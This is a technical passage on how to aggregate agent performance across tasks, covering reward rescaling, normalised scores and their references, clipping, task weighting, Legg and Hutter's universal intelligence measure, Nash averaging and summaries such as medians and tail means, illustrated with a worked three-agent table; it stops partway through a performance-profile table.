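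Success rates avoid part of the problem because they have no arbitrary scale, since every rate lies between 0 and 1. This is one reason to prefer them to returns, but a success on one task still need not be worth as much as a success on another. *Generalizability of Large Language Model-Based Agents* (2025) reports that the most widely used aggregate measure of how well language-model agents generalise is a weighted average of success rates over categories such as online shopping and administrative work. Some benchmarks weight each category by its number of test samples, and others by judgements of importance or difficulty.

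Some benchmarks use weights to put different tasks in a common unit. OmegaUse-OfficeVal, a benchmark mentioned in the survey *Work Agents* (2026), weights each task by recorded human labour time or by a stand-in for its price. *Work Agents* treats the resulting totals as performance scores, "not measures of economic return", and requires researchers to state where the weights come from. This distinction is reasonable because an agent that completes tasks priced at €1,000 has not necessarily earned anyone €1,000, since somebody may have to check its work and pay for its mistakes on other tasks.

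In most collections of games and simulated robots, the rewards have no common unit. Designers chose the rewards for each task separately, often just to make training work, so the rescaling argument applies in full.

### Adding a constant to every reward

Designers can also shift rewards by adding the same number c at every step. If every episode lasts T steps and there is no discounting, each policy's return rises by cT. With a discount rate γ below 1, it rises by c(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ), also the same for all policies. So the shift doesn't change which policy is best or how agents rank by their summed returns.

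Percentages do change, however. On the raw sums, A is 42% ahead of B, but if every agent had 10,000 more points on Task 1, A would be only 2% ahead, with the same lead in points. Statements such as "A generalises 42% better than B" therefore make no sense unless the zero point is meaningful.

When the length of an episode depends on what the agent does, adding a constant can change the task itself. If N is the number of steps in an episode under policy π, the new expected return without discounting is

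J(π) + c·E[N]

Adding a positive constant c to every reward gives the agent an extra c for each step it prolongs the episode. In the textbook maze, where every step gives a reward of −1, adding 1 to every reward makes every return 0, so all policies are equally good. Adding 2 instead turns returns of −16 and −40 into 16 and 40, so the best policy is to stay in the maze for as long as possible.

A tester who wants to avoid negative numbers should therefore add a constant to the finished returns, not to the rewards. Adding 100 to each agent's return on Task 3 gives A 20, B 70 and C 100. Every agent gains the same amount regardless of episode length, so their order on the task stays the same.

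### Normalised scores

The usual remedy shifts and rescales the returns of each task separately. The tester chooses a low reference return L and a high reference return U for the task, and converts an agent's return R into

normalised score = (R − L) / (U − L)

An agent that matches the low reference gets 0, and one that matches the high reference gets 1. Multiplying all the task's rewards by a positive number k makes R, L and U k times as large, so k cancels out. A constant added to every return cancels in both subtractions. The score therefore no longer depends on the scale of the rewards or on a constant added to the returns, provided the tester measures the references under the same rewards as the agents.

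With random play as L and reference play as U, the table becomes:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.375 |
| Agent B | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.675 |
| Agent C | 0.7 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.675 |

A falls from first place to last, and B and C tie. Awarding 100 points per object in Task 4 would no longer make any difference.

Normalising cancels only the effects of multiplying returns by a constant or adding a constant to them. Two reward functions, such as the textbook's −1 per step and the discounted reward of 1 at the exit, can agree on the best route through a maze and still be related in a more complicated way. Suppose the reference player escapes in 16 steps, random play always takes 400, and an agent takes 40. Under −1 per step, the agent's normalised score is (−40 + 400)/(−16 + 400), or about 0.94. Under the other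 reward with γ = 0.99, the same route scores about 0.78, because discounting makes early delays reduce the return more than late ones. Normalised scores therefore still depend partly on the designer's choice of reward, and two tasks with scores of 0.8 need not show the same degree of skill.

### Choosing the references

Random play is a common lower reference. It is easy to measure, and a score of 0 then means the agent does no better than chance. But an agent can sometimes beat chance without any skill. On Atari Tennis, random play scores −24 in the results of Bellemare and colleagues, and a policy that never plays scores 0. UCT, a search method that tries out moves in a copy of the game before choosing one, scores 2.8. On a scale where random play is 0 and UCT is 1, never playing scores 0.90.

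Dividing every score by a single reference score works badly. Bellemare and colleagues tried using the absolute value of the random player's score. In Freeway, random play scores almost nothing, so ordinary scores of 10 to 20 turned into thousands, while in Asteroids no learning method got above 1. The method would fail on the table of three agents, because random play returns 0 on three of the four tasks. Bellemare and colleagues also tried scaling scores to the range between the worst and best of 37 simple baseline agents, all but one of which repeat a single action all or nearly all of the time.

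*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) reports that Atari researchers typically use an average human as the upper reference. This makes a score of 1 easy to interpret, but Bellemare and colleagues point out that people often play without trying to maximise the score, and that they bring knowledge from outside the game. The choice of person also matters. The beginner in the 2012 study scored −2 in Boxing, slightly worse than random play at −1. With those two as references, U − L is negative and the scale is reversed. The method that scored 44 would get −45, and the one that scored −3 would get 2.

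Some researchers use an expert agent instead. Narendra, Maribjonov and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Manipulation Using Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, tested simulated robot arms on tasks such as picking up a cube and opening a cabinet. Their lower reference is a random policy, and their upper reference is an expert or the best result from training on that task alone. They normalise returns because 50 might be excellent on one task and poor on another. An expert trained on a single task is a demanding reference for an agent that has to do several, but the expert's performance depends on how much effort went into training it.

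The best known result can also serve as the upper reference. *Policy Information Capacity* (Furuta, Matsushima and colleagues, 2021) uses the best return that any learning algorithm or randomly generated policy achieved, and takes the worst return among the random policies as the lower reference. The paper uses this formula to rate the difficulty of tasks, but it also works for agents. Its weakness is that an agent's normalised score changes when a better result sets a new upper reference. The best learning method in the 2012 Atari study scored 987 on Asterix, which would be normalised to 1 if only learning methods counted. With UCT's score of 290,700 as the upper reference, the same 987 becomes about 0.002. This problem disappears where the rules fix the highest possible return. Agarwal and colleagues, for example, divide returns in the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated control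 tasks, by the maximum of 1,000.

Testers can also take the reference scores from the agents under test. In another of their schemes, Bellemare and colleagues gave the worst method in each game 0 and the best 1. This keeps every score between 0 and 1, but a method can get 1 while playing badly. BASS got 1 on Venture with a game score of 66, far below human play, because the other methods scored 0. With only two agents, every score is 0 or 1 unless they tie, so an agent's mean reflects only how many games it won.

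In *AgentBench*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2023) evaluated 27 language models in eight environments, from databases to web shopping. A plain average would have favoured environments where scores are generally high, so they divided each score by the mean score of all tested models in that environment and fixed these divisors for future use. The divisor is 30.7 for web shopping but 3.5 for lateral thinking puzzles, in which the model works out a strange story by asking yes-or-no questions. One point on the puzzles therefore counts almost nine times as much as one on web shopping. If a later model scored 100 in all eight environments, 35% of its total would come from the puzzles, because the models tested in 2023 scored low on them.

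This method needs a sensible zero point. On Task 3 of the table, all returns are negative or zero and their mean is about −37. Dividing the returns by this mean gives A 2.2, B 0.8 and C 0, which reverses the agents' order. The tester can avoid this by first subtracting the return of random play. B's mean score is then 1.34 and C's is 1.03, because Task 4, where the three agents do worst on average, has the most weight. But if two more agents are added, each matching reference play on Task 4 and doing no better than random on the rest, the mean on Task 4 rises and the other means fall. C then leads B by 1.71 to 1.56, although neither agent's returns have changed. Fixing the divisors, as Liu and colleagues did, prevents such reversals, but the weights then depend on whichever models took part first.

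Finally, each score can be divided by another algorithm's score on the same task. Papers that use Procgen often divide by PPO's score, since most new methods build on PPO. This shows how much the new method adds, but it gives enormous scores on games where PPO does badly. If the reference were agent C, B's score on Task 4 would be 7 divided by 0, which is undefined. Agarwal and colleagues found that PPO-normalised scores are typically heavy-tailed, so a few games have a large influence on the mean. They recommend normalising by the estimated minimum and maximum score of each game instead.

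### A reference is a hidden weight

Written out for n tasks, the mean normalised score is

mean = Σᵢ wᵢ(Rᵢ − Lᵢ), where wᵢ = 1 / (n(Uᵢ − Lᵢ))

This is still a weighted sum of returns. Each task's weight depends on the gap between the random and reference players' scores, and a smaller gap means a heavier weight. In the table, one escape from the maze in Task 2 counts as much as 1,000 points in the arcade game, 100 points in the driving test or ten hidden objects. These equivalences result from how well the two players happened to do, not from anyone's deliberate choice.

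The tie between B and C depends on the reference scores. C is ahead by 0.1 on Task 1 and by 0.3 each on Tasks 2 and 3, while B is ahead by 0.7 on Task 4. Suppose the tester replaces the reference player on Task 1 with a champion who scores 2,000. C's lead on that task shrinks to 0.05, and B wins. Or suppose Task 4 has always offered a speed bonus that none of the three agents earned, and the new reference player there is a champion who scores 20. B's lead on that task shrinks to 0.35, and C wins.

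The table below gives the mean scores under these and other references. The last two rows use returns above random play.

| Reference | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original references | 0.375 | 0.675 | 0.675 |
| Task 1 upper reference doubled | 0.263 | 0.600 | 0.588 |
| Task 4 upper reference doubled | 0.350 | 0.588 | 0.675 |
| Worst and best of the three agents | 0.321 | 0.563 | 0.583 |
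| Mean of the three agents | 0.631 | 1.341 | 1.028 |
| Agent A as the rival | 1.000 | 2.792 | 2.694 |

A is last in every row, so we can be fairly confident that it generalises worse than B and C, at least with these choices of references. The order of B and C is uncertain because it changes with the references even though the agents' behaviour stays the same. According to the second premise, the raw sum has the same fault.

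Normalising is still an improvement, because a reference is easier to discuss than a reward scale. People can argue about whether a competent player is the right standard for an arcade game, and they can measure that player's score again. If testers publish the raw returns and both references for every task, readers who prefer another standard can recompute the scores. Lanctot and colleagues propose ranking the agents within each task and counting each ranking as a vote, which avoids comparing scores between tasks.

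### One game in fifty-five

A task gets extreme weight when the gap between its two reference scores is small compared with the scores agents can achieve. In Zaxxon, a shooting game, the best of the 37 baseline agents of Bellemare and colleagues scored 2.0. A learning method called LSH scored 3,365. With references of 0 and 2, that is a normalised score of about 1,700, which adds about 30 to LSH's average over 55 games. LSH looks far superior to the other methods on that average, and Bellemare and colleagues attribute this entirely to Zaxxon. In direct comparisons with BASS, one of those methods, LSH is significantly better on 17 games and significantly worse on 36.

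Human references are less extreme but can have the same effect. Agarwal and colleagues compared algorithms on 55 Atari games, with scores normalised so that random play was 0 and an average human was 1. Two of the algorithms, DreamerV2 and M-IQN, had normalised scores above 50 on James Bond, so this game alone added more than 0.9 to each of their means. An agent that scored 50 on James Bond and played the other 54 games at random would have a mean of 0.91, almost as high as the mean of 1 for an agent that matched the human on every game.

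A score of 50 in James Bond is a real achievement, since the agent improves on random play by 50 times as much as the human does, but it is little evidence of how well the agent plays the other games. Readers can spot when such a score has inflated the mean by comparing the mean with a summary less sensitive to extremes, such as the median.

### Clipping

Some testers prevent extreme scores by clipping them, which means replacing every normalised score above 1 with 1. James Bond would then contribute at most 1/55, or about 0.02, to the mean. Narendra and colleagues also replace negative scores with 0, then multiply the result by 1,000, so that 0 means no better than chance and 1,000 means at least as good as the expert.

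Clipping scores at 1 treats improvements beyond the reference as unimportant. This is reasonable if reaching the reference means the task is finished, such as when a drawer is fully open. It makes less sense when the reference is a beginner's score at an arcade game. Agents that score 1.1 and 50 both receive a score of 1, and once most agents exceed the reference, the task no longer distinguishes between them.

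Clipping can also change the ranking. An agent that scores 2 and 0.5 on two tasks has a mean of 1.25, compared with 0.9 for an agent that scores 0.9 on both. After clipping, the first agent's mean falls to 0.75, below the second agent's. Clipping therefore favours agents that do adequately on every task over agents that do very well on some and poorly on others. Under the original references, A, B and C have scores between 0 and 1 on every task, so clipping does not affect them.

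Agarwal and colleagues use the same idea in their optimality gap, the average amount by which scores fall short of a target, usually 1. With a target of 1, it equals 1 minus the mean of the scores after clipping them at 1. They state that this assumes gains beyond the target are not very important. On the Atari games, the optimality gap ranked the algorithms differently from the median and from the interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of the scores. Recent algorithms had typically improved overall relative to humans, but seemed to do worse on games where they were still below human level. In the optimality gap, points above the target on other games do not offset those shortfalls.

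Clipping at 0 also hides how far agents fall below the lower reference. Under KAGE-Bench's altered image filters, the trained agents succeeded 11% of the time, while a simple policy of always moving right and jumping succeeded 59% of the time. With that policy as the lower reference and complete success as the upper one, the agents' normalised score is about −1.2. Clipping changes this to 0, the same score as an agent that matches the simple policy.

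The result also depends on whether the tester clips scores before or after averaging. Suppose an agent scores 0 in half of its episodes and 2 in the other half. Its average is 1, which clipping at 1 doesn't change, so the agent appears to match the reference. Clipping each episode's score first gives an average of 0.5, which reflects the episodes it failed.

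## Equal weights, chosen weights and adversarial weights

Once the scores are on comparable scales, a tester still has to decide how much each task should count. The ordinary mean counts every task equally, but this is also a choice, because the result depends on which tasks are on the list and how many there are of each kind.

### The mean as a random draw

Let sᵢ(π) be the normalised score of policy π on task i. Any weights that are not negative and add up to 1 give an aggregate score

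score(π) = w₁s₁(π) + w₂s₂(π) + … + wₙsₙ(π)

The weighted mean of an agent's scores is its expected score on a task drawn at random, where task i has probability wᵢ. The ordinary mean sets every weight to 1/n, so it is the expected score on a task drawn uniformly from the test list. Anyone who ranks agents by their ordinary means is therefore in effect claiming that this uniform draw is the right standard.

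The tie between B and C at 0.675 depends on that claim. C's lead over B is

0.1w₁ + 0.3w₂ + 0.3w₃ − 0.7w₄

which is exactly zero when all four weights are ¼. Moving any weight from Task 4 to another task puts C ahead, and moving any weight the other way puts B ahead.

Equal weights are easy to defend for tasks sampled from a generator. For a hand-picked collection of video games, however, the equally weighted mean only describes an agent's expected score on a game drawn at random from that collection.

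### Duplicate tasks

Suppose the tester adds three copies of Task 2 that differ only in wall colour, which doesn't affect any of the agents. Four of the seven tasks are now the same maze. C's mean rises to 0.814, while B's is 0.686 and A's is 0.3. If the tester adds three copies of Task 4 instead, B's and A's means are still 0.686 and 0.3, but C's falls to 0.386. In both cases the agents' abilities are unchanged, and the tester has learned nothing new about them.

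*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) shows how adding a redundant task can reverse a ranking. In its example, three agents average 86, 85 and 84 on three tasks. The tester then adds a minor variant of the third task, on which every agent scores within one point of its score on the original. The averages become 84, 85 and 88.

Duplicates are sometimes appropriate. If the agent will face mazes from a generator that produces one kind half the time, that kind should make up about half of the sample. Duplicates become a problem when their number depends on something irrelevant, such as how easy a task is to vary.

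Near-copies are also hard to recognise from scores alone. In the table of three agents, each agent has the same normalised score on Task 2 as on Task 3, although one is a maze and the other a driving test. A program that searched the results for redundant tasks would flag this pair. A fourth agent that can drive but can't find its way out of a maze would show that the tasks are different.

### Weight per task or per family

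An obvious remedy is to average within each task family, then average across the families. Four versions of one maze would then together count as much as a single driving test, and B and C would tie again.

The two methods can give quite different results on real benchmarks. In Avalon, the survival game, the strongest agent trained only on basic tasks averaged 0.27 on the sixteen basic tasks and 0.04 on the four compositional ones. Its overall score is 0.22 if each task has equal weight and 0.16 if each group does. In KAGE-Bench, by contrast, the average success rate on the altered pictures is 0.36 with either method. But the layout colour group contains only one of the 34 pairs, so that pair's weight rises from 3% when all pairs count equally to 17% when the six groups do.

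Weighting by family also requires deciding what the families are. Task 2 could be grouped with Task 3 as a navigation task, since both involve steering along a route, or with Task 4 as a search task, since the agent has to find an exit in Task 2 and hidden objects in Task 4.

| Weighting | Weights of Tasks 1 to 4 | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal per task | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 0.375 | 0.675 | 0.675 |
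| Three extra copies of Task 2 | 1/7, 4/7, 1/7, 1/7 | 0.300 | 0.686 | 0.814 |
| Three extra copies of Task 4 | 1/7, 1/7, 1/7, 4/7 | 0.300 | 0.686 | 0.386 |
| Tasks 2 and 3 as one family | 1/3, 1/6, 1/6, 1/3 | 0.433 | 0.667 | 0.567 |
| Tasks 2 and 4 as one family | 1/3, 1/6, 1/3, 1/6 | 0.433 | 0.667 | 0.733 |

B wins under the first grouping and C under the second. Per-family weighting is still the better default when the number of tasks in each family just reflects how the tester happened to produce them. People may then disagree about the boundaries between families instead of the number of tasks, but they can at least argue about those boundaries before they see any results.

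### Weighting every possible task by its simplicity

A more ambitious approach removes the list altogether and tests the agent, in principle, on everything. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define an agent's intelligence as its ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and give this a mathematical form:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ in E

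E is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe, subject to a condition on rewards. V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. An environment here includes its rewards, so it is a task in the sense used so far. The agent observes its rewards as it acts and may learn from them.

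The condition is that rewards are never negative and never total more than 1 in any environment. This keeps every V finite without discounting, and no single game can dominate the score the way Atlantis dominated the Atari totals. But it does not normalise scores in the sense of the previous section. An environment whose best possible total is 0.01 can add only a hundredth as much to the score as an equally complex one whose best possible total is 1.

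Equal weights do not work here because E is infinite, so any equal weight above zero would add up to infinity. Legg and Hutter instead halve the weight for every extra bit of complexity, so an environment that takes 20 bits to describe counts 1,024 times as much as one that takes 30.

Legg and Hutter favour simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. Most people asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers, but gives 58 as the fifth. On an intelligence test, 10 is the correct answer, and Legg and Hutter want their measure to reward the same preference for simplicity on average. The weight therefore has to depend on how complex an environment is, not how difficult. For example, an elaborate world that gives the maximum reward whatever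 the agent does is complex but very easy.

The measure gives sensible results for some simple cases. Deep Blue, the chess computer, gets a very low score, because chess has a small weight and Deep Blue can do nothing else. A basic program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward gets a higher score, because it can exploit simple regularities in many environments.

*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that under Legg and Hutter's weights, an agent's score depends almost entirely on environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less, although almost all environments are more complex. Part of this is unavoidable, because whenever infinitely many weights add up to a finite total, some finite set of tasks has nearly all of the weight. But Legg and Hutter's weights put the simplest environments in that set. A realistic driving simulator might take millions of bits to describe,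 so its weight would be practically zero, and driving well would have no measurable effect on an agent's score.

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to measure performance over a wide range of environments, but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for giving simpler ones more weight. Occam's razor is advice on what to believe when the evidence leaves several hypotheses open. It doesn't follow that simple tasks matter more to the people who will use an agent, especially if they already know what they want it for.

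The most damaging objection is that K, the length of the shortest program, depends on the programming language, or more precisely on the choice of universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. Legg and Hutter note that switching machines changes K by at most a constant, which should be small for reasonable machines. But a change of only 10 bits in K changes a weight by a factor of 1,024. Hibbard's *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* shows that the measure can be unbiased only if the machine is constrained in some way.

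In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) prove how bad the dependence can be, using a slightly different version of the measure that discounts rewards. Their main example is AIXI, a theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score on a given machine because it maximises expected reward under the same weights. To make AIXI fail, they imagine an environment in which only the first action matters. AIXI's first action leads to a reward of 0 forever, and any other leads to a reward of 1 forever. They then construct weights that give this environment a share of 1 − ε, for an arbitrarily small ε. AIXI then scores at most ε, and any agent that starts with a different action scores at least 1 − ε.

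The same method can inflate the score of any agent that a computer can run. Leike and Hutter add an environment that behaves normally until the agent departs from a chosen policy, and then gives no further reward. With enough weight on this environment, the chosen policy scores almost as high as possible, even if it does nothing. They regard the machines behind these results as unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. Hutter also co-wrote the original proposal, so he is criticising his own work.

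K is also impossible to compute exactly. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) avoid computing it by sampling environments. They generate random programs in a language with only a handful of symbols and use each program as an environment, which reads the agent's action and outputs an observation and a reward between −100 and 100. They discard programs that run for too long. Short programs are generated more often than long ones, so they already carry more weight in the score, which is the mean reward over the sample. Each program also runs a second time with the signs of its rewards flipped, so that random play has an expected score of zero.

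With 10,000 sampled programs for most agents and 100,000 steps per episode, the agents ranked in the order Legg and Veness expected, from random play up to an approximation of AIXI. In shorter episodes the approximation no longer ranked first, because it learned slowly. Changing the number of symbols on the machine's tape, or the order of its outputs, made little difference. Simple tasks were common but did not dominate the sample. Almost 40% of the programs had ten symbols or fewer, and many of those with around 30 seemed incomprehensible to the researchers. These results are some evidence that a plain machine is usable in practice, although Legg and Veness acknowledge that they tried only one, apart from minor modifications.

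### Nash averaging

Legg and Hutter fix the weights before any agent takes the test. Balduzzi and colleagues instead calculate them from the results, with the aim of making duplicates harmless. Their method, Nash averaging, works as follows when agents face tasks:

1. Normalise the scores and arrange them in a grid S, with a row for each agent and a column for each task.
2. Imagine a game between two players. One picks an agent, or a mixture p of agents, and the other picks a task, or a mixture q of tasks. The first player wins the expected score, pᵀSq, and the second loses the same amount.
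3. Find an equilibrium, which is a pair of mixtures such that neither player could do better by changing only their own.
4. If there are several equilibria, take the one with the greatest entropy, meaning the one that spreads the weights as evenly as possible.
5. Use the task player's mixture as the weights, and give each agent its weighted mean.

In the table of three agents, the task player chooses weights to minimise the score of whichever agent the opponent picks. With equal weights, the opponent could pick B or C and score 0.675. B is slightly weaker on Task 1 than on the other tasks, so the task player puts more weight on Task 1. If Task 1 has weight x, B scores 0.7 − 0.1x and A scores 0.2 + 0.7x, which are equal at x = 0.625. If x is any higher, the opponent would switch to A and score more.

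The task player still has 0.375 to distribute. C scores 1 on Tasks 2 and 3, so their combined weight must not exceed 0.2, or C would become the best choice. Any division within that limit is an equilibrium. The most even one gives 0.1 to each of Tasks 2 and 3 and 0.175 to Task 4. The results are:

- Agent A: 0.625 × 0.9 + 0.375 × 0.2 = 0.6375
- Agent B: 0.625 × 0.6 + 0.375 × 0.7 = 0.6375
- Agent C: 0.625 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.175 × 0 = 0.6375

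All three agents tie, including A, which came last under every earlier set of weights and references except the raw sum. The other player's mixture is one eighth A, seven eighths B and no C.

Ties for the top score are normal with this method, because every agent with a positive share in the first player's mixture must earn the same score. Otherwise, that player would drop the worse ones. The weights are chosen against the best mixture of agents rather than against each agent separately, so an agent's score can be higher than its worst case. A scores only 0.2 on three of the tasks, but it benefits from the weight placed where B scores poorly.

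### Are duplicates really harmless?

Balduzzi and colleagues state as a theorem that redundant copies of a task make no difference. Their proof shows that dividing a task's weight among its copies always gives an equilibrium of the larger game. This is enough to prove the theorem if the original game has only one equilibrium for the tasks, but if it has several, the copies can change which of them is the most even.

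Adding three extra copies of Task 2 to the table changes nothing, and all three agents still tie. But with three extra copies of Task 4, the most even choice gives a weight of 0.0625 to each of the six tasks other than Task 1. A and B stay at 0.6375, while C falls to 0.5625 and is now last. Deleting Task 3, whose scores repeat those of Task 2, lowers C to 0.625. These shifts are far smaller than the one from 0.814 to 0.386 under equal weights, so the method reduces the effect of duplicates but doesn't always remove it.

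### Human play and Atari games

Balduzzi and colleagues applied the method to published results for 20 agents on 54 Atari games. The agents included well-known learning algorithms, random play, a policy that does nothing, and a human. Balduzzi and colleagues found that the human tied for first place. They suggest that published averages are superhuman because the collection has more games that current agents play well than games that test specifically human skills.

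The result shows that on some mixture of the 54 games, none of the other agents beats the human. A plain mean over all the games would not reveal this, but the claim is modest, because a few games at which people are much better could be enough to produce such a mixture. Balduzzi and colleagues did not confirm that they had found the most even equilibrium. The human would still tie for the top score in any other equilibrium, because an agent with a positive share in one equilibrium gets the top score in all of them. The scores of agents without a share could change, as C's does in the table.

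Lanctot and colleagues tested the method on eight algorithms and 54 Atari games. On raw scores, all the weight would go to Skiing. After normalisation, it goes to Assault (0.36), Boxing (0.29), Breakout (0.26) and Venture (0.09), so the results on the other 50 games have no effect on the scores. Four of the eight algorithms tie for first at 0.389.

They then added two rows to the data, one for random play and one for a human. Four games again determined the result, but only Breakout remained from the original four. Montezuma's Revenge, which previously had zero weight, received the largest weight, 0.40. The human joined the tie for first and one of the algorithms dropped out of it, although the algorithms' scores had not changed.

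On AgentBench, web shopping gets 86.5% of the weight and household tasks get the remaining 13.5%. Web shopping is the only environment where GPT-4 did not come first. GPT-3.5-turbo, a weaker model from the same developer, therefore ties with GPT-4 at 0.889.

The same thing happens in the small table. If the evaluator leaves out agent A, the weights become 0.875 for Task 1 and 0.125 for Task 4, and Tasks 2 and 3 no longer count. An evaluator comparing B and C would hardly expect the importance of a driving test to depend on whether A took part.

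This concentration of weight follows partly from the method's main advantage, because a rule that ignores copies has to ignore most of a redundant test set. But the 54 games are not obviously redundant, since Lanctot and colleagues found that no two of them rank the eight algorithms in the same order. Concentrating the weight also makes the score depend heavily on chance variation in a few games. Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge that an equilibrium can jump when the scores change slightly. In one of their examples, where agents play each other, a tiny change moves an agent's weight from half the total to all of it.

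Lanctot and colleagues also object to the aim of ensuring that copies of a task make no difference, because an evaluator who considers mazes twice as important as driving then can't express this by listing the maze twice. Their own voting method lets the evaluator choose these weights.

Balduzzi and colleagues concede that the method is only as good as its data, that it can't detect differences between tasks unless they affect the tested agents, and that it takes control away from users who may have good reasons to disagree with its weights. They expect it to work best with a wide variety of agents and tasks. It seems most useful for finding weaknesses, since it gives the largest weights to tasks on which even the best mixture of agents struggles. A drawback of using it to measure how well one agent generalises is that the result depends on the other agents in the comparison.

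### Weights from expected use

A buyer who knows what an agent is for can set each weight to the share of the work that the task represents. Suppose the four tasks stand for four kinds of job, and jobs like Task 4 make up a share t of the total, with the rest divided equally among the other three. C's lead over B is then

0.7 × ((1 − t)/3 − t)

which is zero when t is one quarter. The buyer should choose C if searching for hidden objects is less than a quarter of the work, and B if it is more. A is the best choice only if jobs like Task 1 make up more than 62.5% of the work and those like Tasks 2 and 3 less than 20% together. A rough idea of the mix is often enough to make the decision, even when nobody could defend an exact set of weights.

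Weighting tasks by frequency alone works poorly when some failures are much worse than others. If an emergency stop is necessary on one drive in 10,000, an agent that always fails to stop loses only 0.0001 of its score. If such a failure does 10,000 times as much harm as an ordinary one, emergency stops should have about half of the total weight. In general, a task's weight should be proportional to how often it occurs multiplied by how much a given difference in score matters on that task.

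Different people can justify these two factors. A warehouse operator can support the frequencies with records of past jobs, although the mix of jobs may change once the agent is in use. The severity of a failure is partly a value judgement, and the harm may fall on someone other than the operator. A pedestrian would probably give emergency stops more weight than a delivery company that wants its vans to arrive on time.

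Legg and Veness describe a general version of such weights. If the reference machine closely resembled the real world, the probability of each challenge in the test would match its real-world likelihood. They add that such a machine would be far more difficult to develop than a simple one. Its designers would also need to know how likely the challenges are, which depends on who is using the agent. A developer who sells the same agent to hospitals and game studios has no single mix of tasks on which to base the weights. The developer can publish the score for each task and a separate weighted total for each kind of customer, and buyers whose work looks different can calculate their own totals.

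## Averages, medians, percentiles and worst cases

Any weighted mean lets a high score on one task make up for a failure on another. With equal weights, B and C tie at 0.675, although B is fairly good at all four tasks and C cannot do Task 4 at all. Other summaries treat low, middle and high scores differently, usually after sorting them. In ascending order, A's normalised scores are 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.9; B's are 0.6, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.7; and C's are 0, 0.7, 1 and 1.

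| Summary | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.375 | 0.675 | 0.675 |
| Median | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.85 |
| Interquartile mean | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.85 |
| Optimality gap, target 1 (lower is better) | 0.625 | 0.325 | 0.325 |
| Geometric mean | 0.29 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 20th percentile | 0.2 | 0.66 | 0.42 |
| Mean of the worst two scores | 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| Minimum | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0 |

A fifth of the scores lie below the 20th percentile. With only four scores, finding it requires straight-line interpolation between neighbouring scores. C comes first by the median and the interquartile mean, and B comes first in the last four rows. A never comes first, but it beats C on the minimum and the geometric mean.

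### What each summary ignores

The median is the middle score, or the midpoint of the two middle scores when the number of scores is even. C's median would still be 0.85 if it scored 0.7 on Task 4 instead of 0, because that score would be in the lower half either way. Agarwal and colleagues point out that an algorithm can score zero on nearly half of its games without affecting its median.

The median also depends on how many tasks of each kind are on the list, sometimes more than the mean does. Adding three more copies of Task 4 lowers C's mean from 0.675 to 0.386, but it lowers the median from 0.85 to 0, because C then fails on four of the seven tasks.

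The interquartile mean drops the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. With four scores, it averages the middle two, so it equals the median, but with eight it would average four. An outlier such as the James Bond score cannot dominate it, and it uses the values of half the scores instead of just the one or two that determine the median. But it ignores complete failure on up to a quarter of the tasks. An agent that drives perfectly on three out of four roads and crashes on the rest would get an interquartile mean of 1.

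An agent's minimum is its lowest score on any task in the test. Its weighted mean can't be lower than this, whatever the weights, so the minimum is useful to someone who doesn't know how often each task will occur. Duplicating a task doesn't change the minimum. However, the minimum depends on a single task, so one unsolvable task puts every agent at the bottom of the scale. Adding tasks can lower the minimum but never raise it, so a minimum over 50 tasks is not comparable with one over 1,000.

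A tail mean is the average of the worst few per cent of the scores. It is a compromise between the minimum and the ordinary mean, and moves gradually from the first to the second as the share of scores grows to 100%. In a test with 1,000 tasks, the worst 5% are 50 tasks, so one unsolvable task has only a small effect. Agarwal and colleagues suggest averaging the bottom 25% of runs for readers mainly interested in progress on the hardest tasks. For the worst one, two and three scores, B's tail means are 0.6, 0.65 and 0.67, while C's are 0, 0.35 and 0.57 and catch up with B's only when all four scores are included.

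The optimality gap, the average shortfall from a target, gives a similar result. B and C tie if the target is 1. If the target is 0.7, B's gap is 0.025 and C's is 0.175, because C's perfect scores on Tasks 2 and 3 then count the same as B's 0.7. When no target is obvious, Agarwal and colleagues suggest plotting the gap for a range of targets.

The geometric mean multiplies the n scores and takes the nth root. Doubling any one score has the same effect, so an improvement from 0.1 to 0.2 counts as much as one from 0.5 to 1. It also solves part of the problem of choosing references. With R, L and U again standing for the return and the low and high references on each task, it is

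geometric mean = (Πᵢ (Rᵢ − Lᵢ))^(1/n) / (Πᵢ (Uᵢ − Lᵢ))^(1/n)

The upper references appear only in the denominator, which is the same for every agent. Replacing a competent player with a champion as the reference therefore multiplies every agent's score by the same factor and cannot change the ranking. With the ordinary mean, the same replacement could put either B or C ahead.

The lower reference still matters, and the geometric mean is unstable near zero. If C found one hidden object in every ten episodes of Task 4, its normalised score there would be 0.01 and its geometric mean would rise from 0 to 0.29, equal to A's. The geometric mean also makes no sense for an agent that does worse than random play on some task, because its normalised score there is negative.

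### Performance profiles

A performance profile shows the whole set of scores instead of reducing it to a number. For each score level, the curve gives the share of results above that level. Some points on the curves of the three agents are:

| Score level | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100% | 100% | 75% |
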